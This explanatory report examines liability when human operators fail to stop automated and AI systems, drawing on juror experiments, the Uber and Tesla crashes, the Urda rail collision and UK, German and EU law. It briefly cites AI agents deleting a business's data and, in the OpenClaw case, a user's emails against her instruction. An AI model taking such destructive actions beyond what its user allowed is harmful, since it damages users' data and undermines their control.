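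An AI system cannot compensate anyone, so blame assigned to it must shift to a person or company if anyone is to answer for the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two of four cases of harm involving generative AI. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. Of the 190 who passed a check in both cases, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself at least once. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

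Three participants first assigned 40 per cent of the fault to the company, 35 to the user, 15 to the AI and 10 to the victim. Their second answers show how the AI's share can change.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and the user take more than a proportional share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

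In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on at least part of the AI's share. Much of this increase was in proportion to the blame they already had. Only 27 per cent of answers raised the victim's or the user's share by more than that proportion, and 17 per cent did so for the user. Which figure matters depends on whether the company should answer for everything its system does. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the law, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

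### Doctors who overrule AI

Doctors have to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice, and research on clinical AI shows how people judge them afterwards. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The American averages were:

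| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Patient received a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Overruling the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, regardless of which dose the patient received. Giving a non-standard dose lowered it by 0.29 points. Both German groups also rated following the AI as more reasonable overall. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and every scenario ended in harm, but they give a doctor who fears blame a reason to agree with the AI.

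People in one experiment were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed if an AI system had flagged it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9 per cent found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too.

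When participants learnt that half of the AI's alerts were false, the first figure fell to 48.8 per cent. People evidently make some allowance for unreliable alarms. They may have made too much, because a patient flagged by such an AI still has a 50 per cent chance of a brain bleed. Under the earlier rule, which weighs the burden of intervening against the harm, that chance easily justifies another look at the scan.

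*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment by the same research team, which tested with 282 participants whether a radiologist's working methods affected blame. The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's alert, and 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice. A second reading shows effort and may catch some errors. But a hospital could also require it mainly to protect itself from blame, and the extra time would then benefit the hospital more than its patients.

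Attitudes to AI may shift as people get used to it. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that perceptions of AI and of human liability were "evolving quickly". But the chemotherapy results changed little when Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the American experiment a few years later.

### Responsibility and the ability to control

Many people think that a person's responsibility for a harm should not exceed their ability to control it. This principle sets only an upper limit. For example, a passenger who could have grabbed the steering wheel is less responsible for a crash than the driver, even if both could have prevented it, because steering was the driver's job.

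To apply the limit, an investigator has to estimate how much difference the operator could have made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one situation 95 in 100 distracted drivers would crash, and so would 80 in 100 attentive drivers. Of the 95 crashes, 80 would have happened anyway, so distraction accounts for 15, or about 16 per cent. In an easier situation where only 10 in 100 attentive drivers would crash, distraction accounts for 85 of the 95, or about 89 per cent. The distracted drivers behave equally badly in both situations, but in the first the car gave even attentive drivers little chance of avoiding a crash. Tests with representative users can supply these figures.

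Operators' own sense of responsibility only roughly matches how much control they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system left them with six, four, two or one possible actions, and they had up to seven seconds to choose. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

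Faas and colleagues found that people with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, even though none of their options could have prevented the final crash. A designer could therefore make operators feel responsible by adding a second option that is no better than the first, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. They also found that people made more accurate decisions only when they had a single action left, so the safest design was also the one in which operators felt least responsible.

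Agreeing to supervise an automated system does not give an operator the ability to do it. Mackworth's volunteers agreed to watch a pointer, and within half an hour they were missing more of its jumps. Yet people often defend blaming operators on the grounds that they accepted the duty. Many participants in the Delft experiment reasoned this way, saying that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known from its manual what to expect. Their argument is a good one for things a driver can control, such as not playing a film.

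Some lapses are both foreseeable and avoidable. A driver who starts a film can expect to miss a warning, and deserves blame for that choice even if an attentive driver would have crashed too. A wandering mind is just as foreseeable but much harder to avoid. The manufacturer can foresee it at least as well as the driver and can do more about it, for example by designing the car to stop safely without the driver's help.

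Blame may also encourage care. Fear of it probably keeps some drivers off their phones, but it does not shorten the time they need to understand the traffic around them. Blame can also encourage the wrong kind of care, such as agreeing with an AI system because overruling it looks worse. If operators take most of the blame, designers have less reason to improve the system. Awad and colleagues compare this with the period before the 1960s, when American car makers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because drivers were blamed for crashes. Manufacturers made their designs safer only after regulation forced them to.

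### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but few people would accept this as an excuse, because the driver had control earlier, when deciding to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". Someone who lacked control when the harm occurred may still be responsible because of an earlier choice that they controlled and whose risks they could foresee. How far a person is responsible then depends on their control over the whole course of events, including before the emergency.

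Tracing a failure back to an earlier choice can justify blaming an operator who chose to work while too tired to concentrate. Blaming the operator is harder to justify if the employer scheduled a double shift and would have punished a refusal. The failure then traces back to the manager, who had days to arrange more staff, while the operator had seconds to respond.

Designers can also have far more time than operators. Boeing knew years before the 737 MAX crashes that one of its test pilots had responded too slowly, and Citigroup's New York desk already had the kind of block that would have stopped the 2022 order. In both cases, people had evidence of the danger and could have prevented the harm without having to act quickly.

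Tracing an accident back through earlier decisions can go too far, because every accident follows thousands of them, and many look careless only because of what happened next. Fair investigators consider what people knew or should have known at the time, and whether they had a practical alternative. They may still find that a designer relied on a tester, the tester on a specification and the specification on an old assumption, so that each person contributed only a little. Nyilasy and colleagues mention research on "responsibility abundance", in which so many people could be responsible that it is hard to assign responsibility clearly. Holding the organisation responsible can help, since its job was to coordinate those people.

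Sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. For example, an AI agent might cause harm in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, even though its developer and user took every sensible precaution. This is a responsibility gap, a concept that Nyilasy and colleagues credit to Matthias (2004). It differs from misplaced blame, where one person is fairly responsible but someone else is blamed.

| | Somebody else could have prevented the harm | Nobody else could have prevented it |
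|---|---|---|
| The operator could have prevented it | They share the responsibility | The operator is responsible |
| The operator could not have prevented it | Blaming the operator is misplaced | There is a responsibility gap |

*"Could have prevented" includes earlier choices whose risks the person could foresee.*

Misplaced blame and a gap in responsibility need different remedies. When blame is misplaced, investigators should look harder at design, staffing and management. When nobody is to blame, investigators will not find a culprit by looking further, so society has to decide in advance who will help the victims and whether to allow such a system.

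A developer can be responsible for leaving out a safeguard without having predicted the exact failure. A company may prefer to describe misplaced blame as a gap in responsibility, by calling a failure unforeseeable when it had not tested for it. This can sound convincing with AI agents, because nobody can predict everything an agent will do. Perhaps nobody foresaw that OpenClaw would lose Summer Yue's instruction when it condensed a long conversation. But it was foreseeable that an agent with permission to delete emails would sometimes delete the wrong ones, and that its user would need a reliable way to stop it.

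## What the law does when the control was unusable

After a failed intervention, prosecutors can charge the operator, victims can claim compensation from the operator's employer or from the manufacturer, and regulators can penalise the company that built or ran the system. These cases involve different questions about the control, so an unusable control may excuse the operator but count against the manufacturer.

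| Legal route | What the prosecutor, victim or regulator has to show | Effect of poor usability |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal negligence | The operator fell far below a reasonable standard of care, and in most offences this caused the harm | Helps the operator if a careful person would also have failed |
| Employer liability | An employee was negligent at work, or the employer trained, staffed or supervised badly | Weakens the claim based on the employee's mistake and strengthens the one based on the employer's |
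| Product liability | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the harm | Can be the defect |
| Regulatory penalty | The company broke a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt | Matters if the rule requires controls that work in practice |

Employers are often the easiest party to claim from. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, the lawyer Phillip Morgan says this gives victims a "short cut" to compensation. But it applies only if the operator was at fault. If the control was so poor that no reasonable operator could have used it in time, the victim has to show that the employer or the manufacturer was at fault, which takes more technical evidence.

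Regulators can fine a firm for inadequate controls even when nobody was injured, as UK regulators did with Citigroup after its trading error. In the United States, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The charge concerned what Boeing's technical pilots had told the FAA, and did not cover whether ordinary pilots could handle the failure. A jury acquitted one of those technical pilots in 2022, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

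### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The only person inside was an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in its 2019 final report.

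| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The system changed the classification several times, and with each change it discarded the record of how she had been moving |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second |
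| 0.2 seconds before | The system began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped within about 28 metres, assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. With 1.2 seconds left, it could no longer stop in time, but full braking would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles per hour to roughly 16. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving, because the two could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

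The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful as a warning. Even the young adults in the button experiment needed 0.31 seconds to react to a single light they were expecting. But the operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about a second before it. Prosecutors alleged that she was streaming a television programme on her phone, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was reading work messages.

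The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

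McDermid and Porter doubt that Uber could reasonably expect its operators to stay attentive. Experts told them that people can concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most, and Vasquez had been at the wheel for 19 minutes. They also describe an experiment in which Volvo told drivers that an automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they would have to brake themselves. One third braked promptly, one third waited to see what the car would do and braked late, and one third did not brake at all.

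In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They did not publish their reasons. Morgan thought from the start that such a case was unlikely to succeed, because it is notoriously hard to convict a company of manslaughter. In the UK, for example, prosecutors have to show fault by senior management. Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms.

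A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment requires proof that a person recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death, but not that a more careful person would have prevented the death.

When a control is hard to use, it is harder to prove that an operator's distraction caused a death, because an attentive operator might also have failed. Suppose the proportions in Volvo's experiment applied to Tempe and every distracted operator would have hit Herzberg. If late braking would have been enough to save her, one attentive operator in three would still have failed, and distraction would account for about two thirds of the deaths. If late braking would not have been enough, distraction would account for only about one third.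 A civil court usually asks what is more likely than not, so it could find that distraction caused the death in the first case but not in the second. Neither figure comes close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, Volvo's volunteers were not trained test operators, and the NTSB had evidence specific to this road.

The outcome was still lopsided. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away, because she had a real opportunity to prevent the death. But none of Uber's managers faced charges, although they had months to check the camera recordings, keep a second employee in the car or leave Volvo's automatic braking on.

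### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

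McGee, the driver, settled with the victims, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not done enough to check that drivers were paying attention, and had encouraged too much trust by calling the system Autopilot. According to CBT News, Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and the car was not defective. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla said no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

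In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

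The division of fault also affected how much Tesla might have to pay in punitive damages. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed to limit these to three times the compensatory damages. After the verdict, Tesla said this meant three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The victims said it meant three times the full $129 million, which is far more than the jury awarded in punitive damages. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault shifted to the driver would reduce both the compensation Tesla owed and the limit on punitive damages.

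Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and afterwards filed a 71-page motion to overturn the verdict or obtain a new trial, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in a decision published on 20 February 2026 and found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups support the appeal and have asked the court to reject both the size of the punitive award and any duty for car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

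The verdict shows that a jury can blame a driver for looking away and also blame the manufacturer for a design that made looking away more likely or more dangerous. Jurors don't publish reasons, so nobody can tell which of the victims' arguments persuaded them. In the experiments on blame, people also held drivers more responsible than their cars, but no company was questioned about its design, as the manufacturer was for three weeks at trial.

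The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had similar concerns about Autopilot. After it investigated, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and checks on drivers' attention. According to the recall notice, the existing checks might not be enough to prevent misuse. A recall can help all drivers within weeks through a software update, while the Key Largo case took more than six years to reach a verdict.

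### Proceedings after the Urda collision

A judge in Orgaz, in the province of Toledo, opened a criminal investigation on the day of the Urda rail collision. On 26 November the judge extended the secrecy of the file until 28 December at the prosecutors' request, according to elDiario.es's *La investigación del accidente ferroviario de Urda seguirá bajo secreto de sumario* (2026). Oren (2026), in *Spain Extends Secrecy of Investigation into Fatal Urda Train Crash*, notes that the extension does not establish the cause or anyone's liability.

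No court has found anyone responsible, and everyone under investigation is presumed innocent, including the controller who told the AVE's driver to resume normal running. The controller declined to answer the Civil Guard's questions, but reports differ on which inquiry they belonged to. Diario Jaén's *El operario del centro de control de Adif rechaza declarar* places them in the safety inquiry, which is separate from the criminal case, and adds that the controller had been in the custody of the judicial police. Onda Cero's *El trabajador de Adif que ordenó al AVE reanudar* (2026) places them in the investigation of possible criminal responsibility. In either case, Spain's constitution protects the right to remain silent, and using it is not evidence of guilt.

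Under EU law, a railway safety investigation must be independent of any judicial inquiry and must not assign blame. Its investigators depend on staff to explain what was on their screens and how they understood it. Staff have good reason to stay silent if they fear that a prosecutor will read their answers, so a criminal case can make it harder to find out why a control or procedure failed. Prosecutors could reply that 69 deaths warrant a criminal investigation, and that investigators would still have recordings and data if a witness stayed silent.

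Investigators are also looking beyond one person's instruction to the protocols, the sequence of orders and whether similar situations arose in earlier failures of the protection system, according to laSexta's *Los tres ejes que centran la investigación del accidente en Urda* (2026). RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026) reports that Spain's railway accident commission warned in 2025 of "systemic" shortcomings in communications with trains. Vox, an opposition party, has filed a criminal complaint, which is not a charge, against the transport minister, Óscar Puente, for negligent homicide and injury, according to Diario Jaén's *Vox presenta una querella en el Supremo contra Puente*.

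An earlier Spanish case ended with only the driver convicted. In July 2013 a train derailed at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela, killing 80 people. It had approached a curve with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour at about 200, while the driver was on a work-related phone call. No automatic system enforced the limit. A court first convicted both the driver and Andrés Cortabitarte, a former safety director at Adif. In January 2026 an appeal court acquitted Cortabitarte and upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years (Bustos, 2026, *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*). The facts at Urda are different, so the ruling does not predict the outcome there, but it shows that convicting the person who made the last mistake can be much easier than convicting someone who left the system without a safeguard against it.

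### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo both led to long disputes over how much responsibility an inattentive person should bear. Some countries have tried to settle this question in advance.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

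The user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity does not cover other duties, such as insuring the car. It ends if the car issues a transition demand and the period for responding runs out. The Act requires that users be able to perceive the demand, that they have enough time to prepare to take over, and that the car keep driving itself safely in the meantime. If nobody responds, the car must deal with the situation safely.

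These conditions require the control to be usable before the system is authorised, rather than leaving usability to be decided at trial. Their effect depends largely on how the regulator decides how much time is enough. If it uses an average response time, many users will lose their immunity before they have taken control.

The handover also gives users an incentive to delay, because immunity generally ends as soon as they take control, even if the period has not run out. Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so a driver who takes over promptly may become legally responsible when they are driving worst. Courts could allow for this when deciding what to expect of a careful driver who has just taken over, but it would be clearer if the law or official guidance did so.

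An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software defect before they are paid.

Few of these protections apply yet. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. Until the government authorises a car under the Act, a person in the driving seat remains legally responsible as the driver.

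### Germany's duty to retake control

Since a 2017 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed a driver using a highly automated system to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver has to stay alert enough to take over. The driver must retake control without delay when the system requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer operate as intended.

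In German law, "without delay" (*unverzüglich*) means without culpable delay, so the driver does not have to respond instantly. Suppose a driver takes 13 seconds to respond to a car's takeover request. Under the British approach with a 10-second limit, the driver's immunity would already have ended. A German court would ask whether the driver should have responded sooner, and could consider a confusing display or an unusual situation. The German rule is more flexible, but drivers cannot know beforehand how long they have.

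The duty to respond to obvious circumstances is harder on the driver. A burst tyre would be obvious to almost anyone, but faded lane markings might not be obvious to a driver who is reading a book, as the law allows. Courts should judge what would have been obvious to someone who was allowed to look away. Otherwise drivers could be at fault for not watching the road even when they had permission to stop watching it.

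| | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| May the driver look away? | Yes, once the government has authorised the car | Yes, while staying alert enough to take over |
| What ends the protection? | The period after a transition demand runs out, or the user takes control | A takeover request, or obvious circumstances |
| How long does the driver have? | A period built into the system | As long as a careful driver would need |
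| Who pays the victims first? | The car's insurer | The car's keeper, through compulsory insurance |

In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even when the keeper is not at fault. The 2017 law doubled the limits on this liability when an automated system causes the harm, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. German law also presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, so records of when the system requested a takeover are especially valuable to German drivers.

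Under Germany's 2021 rules for driverless vehicles, a "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve manoeuvres, but the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself if it cannot continue. The law thus gives the supervisor decisions that can wait.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

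Software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. The exception is free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates or from its failure to supply a safety update. An update that moves a stop command into a submenu could therefore make a safe product defective.

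Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the directive's preamble, this includes some misuse, such as when a machine user loses concentration. A manufacturer will therefore find it harder to defend a stop button by arguing that it worked for anyone paying full attention. The preamble also states that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. This could apply to an emergency stop sold as a safety device.

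The largest change concerns evidence. If a victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, such as alert logs or usability tests, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
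- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because someone else was also at fault. If a crash like the one in Key Largo led to a successful claim, and the court valued the harm at the same $129 million, the victims could recover all of it from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover the driver's share. In the Florida case, Tesla owed a third of that amount. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, so an operator injured by a machine may receive less than a bystander would.

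The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It would not have covered Citigroup's trading loss or a business's loss of customer records that its AI agent deleted. Claims for such losses depend mainly on contracts, which often limit the software company's liability.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between provider and deployer. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Either party can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

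Suppose a hospital assigns one nurse to oversee 40 automated infusion pumps, and the nurse fails to stop a wrong dose. If the provider's instructions specified at most ten pumps per person, the hospital broke its duty to follow them. If the provider had tested the stop function with only one pump and set no limit, the provider is more at fault. The nurse may have done nothing wrong in either case. Dividing responsibility this way works best when the provider states the conditions under which it tested the control, because the deployer can then compare them with the conditions in its own workplace.

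A provider could try to shift responsibility to the hospital by writing instructions that demand "constant vigilance", or 20 people when the hospital can afford two. Regulators should treat such instructions as a design failure if no ordinary deployer could follow them. As Perez points out, the Act also rarely specifies who is responsible if nobody stops the system in time. The Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a victim who proves that a system broke the human oversight requirements could ask a court to presume that the system was defective.

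### Whether formal compliance protects a manufacturer

Following the rules helps a manufacturer in court but usually does not decide the case. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can use compliance as a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A manufacturer might have this defence if a rule required a stop button on the back of a vehicle and a rescuer could not reach it there, but not if the rule required only a reachable button and the manufacturer chose to put it on the back.

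The EU rules therefore favour the victim, because a product that breaks a safety rule is presumed defective but one that complies is not presumed safe. Florida courts, by contrast, presume that a product is not defective if it met mandatory government standards meant to prevent the harm in question, and that it is defective if it did not. Evidence can rebut either presumption.

American federal law also varies by product. Under the vehicle safety statute, meeting federal safety standards does not exempt a company from liability. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the design of medical devices approved through the FDA's strictest process. The Court reasoned that a jury should not impose requirements different from those the FDA had set after weighing a device's risks and benefits.

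Following industry practice gives less protection from liability than following a law. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. They had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that would have kept them in port. Most other tugs had no radios either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The Chamber's objection to a duty to adopt non-standard features conflicts with this principle.

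Manufacturers have a fair complaint about hindsight. After an accident, it is easy to name an extra alarm or sensor that would have prevented it, but a product with every such feature might be expensive and confusing. A jury also sees one victim and none of the people the design protected. Many American courts therefore weigh the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. Suppose moving an emergency stop costs €40 on each of 5,000 machines, or €200,000 in total, and prevents two injuries that cost €300,000 each. Because the move would prevent €600,000 of harm, leaving the stop where it was is hard to defend, even if every inspector approved it.

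How much weight a court gives a certificate should depend on how the control was tested. If representative users stopped the machine in time during a realistic emergency, the court has good reason to respect the result. An inspector's check of the button deserves much less weight, and giving both the same protection would reward companies for choosing the weaker test. Even a good test shouldn't bring full immunity, because products change and users do things that no test covered.

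### Records that can settle a dispute

The outcome of a dispute about an unusable control usually depends on how much time the operator had and whether a careful person could have acted in that time. Establishing both takes more than one record.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | When the system issued a warning and in what form | Whether the operator noticed it |
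| Control inputs | What the operator pressed, turned or typed, and when | Why |
| System state | The active mode, the software version and what the sensors had detected | Whether the operator knew the mode |
| Video and audio | Where the operator was looking and what people said | What they understood |
| Usability tests | How often ordinary users succeed, and how fast | Whether this operator would have succeeded |

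Suppose a log shows that a car sounded an alert 6 seconds before a collision and that the driver did nothing until after the impact. Suppose also that the manufacturer's tests show that attentive users need a median of 5 seconds to respond, with the same spread as in the earlier driving example. The alert would then have come too late for about 36 per cent of attentive users. The driver may still have been careless, but the log is weaker evidence of that when read alongside the tests.

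Small errors in timing matter when the entire emergency lasts a few seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to record events such as activation, transition demands and overrides, but only to the nearest second. Two events recorded one second apart could have been almost simultaneous or nearly two seconds apart. To compare the car's record with a phone's, investigators also have to establish how far the two clocks differ. Otherwise they may be unable to tell whether a driver picked up the phone before or after the alert.

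Companies usually hold the evidence, and it may be incomplete. In the Key Largo case, the victims accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from just before the crash. An expert working for the victims recovered the material from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not known the data was there. An independent copy, or a rule requiring the company to hand over the data soon after a crash, would make such disputes less likely.

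After the Urda crash, the judge seized the trains' recorders and banned people from removing material (Diario de León, *Accidente de tren de Urda, en Toledo*, 2026). El Español's *La CIAF manda un equipo al centro de control de Atocha* (2026) reported the day after the crash that accident investigators had sent a team to the control centre to collect recordings and data. When the judge later allowed Adif to rebuild the track, it had to document everything it repaired or replaced (Zahinos González, *La jueza de Orgaz autoriza a Adif a reconstruir la vía afectada*, 2026).

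Ordinary accidents get less attention, and the records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. German law requires an automated car's takeover data to be deleted after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a victim has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Deployers should therefore preserve the logs as soon as someone reports a serious incident. Keeping all logs for years would be simpler, but it would also mean storing years of recordings of people at work.

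Victims cannot always rely on official accident reports as evidence. In the United States, federal law bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a civil claim for damages, though they can use many of its factual findings. The rule keeps safety investigators out of disputes over damages, but victims may have to pay their own experts to reanalyse the same data.

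Liability gives manufacturers a reason not to test whether people can use their stop functions. If a test finds that 3 users in 15 fail, a victim's lawyer can use the result as evidence, and a manufacturer that never tests has no such result to disclose. Courts can correct this by treating the failure to test as a fault in itself where a missed stop could kill someone, and by giving credit to companies that find and fix problems. American federal courts already follow part of this approach by generally barring victims from using a later safety improvement to prove that the original design was defective.
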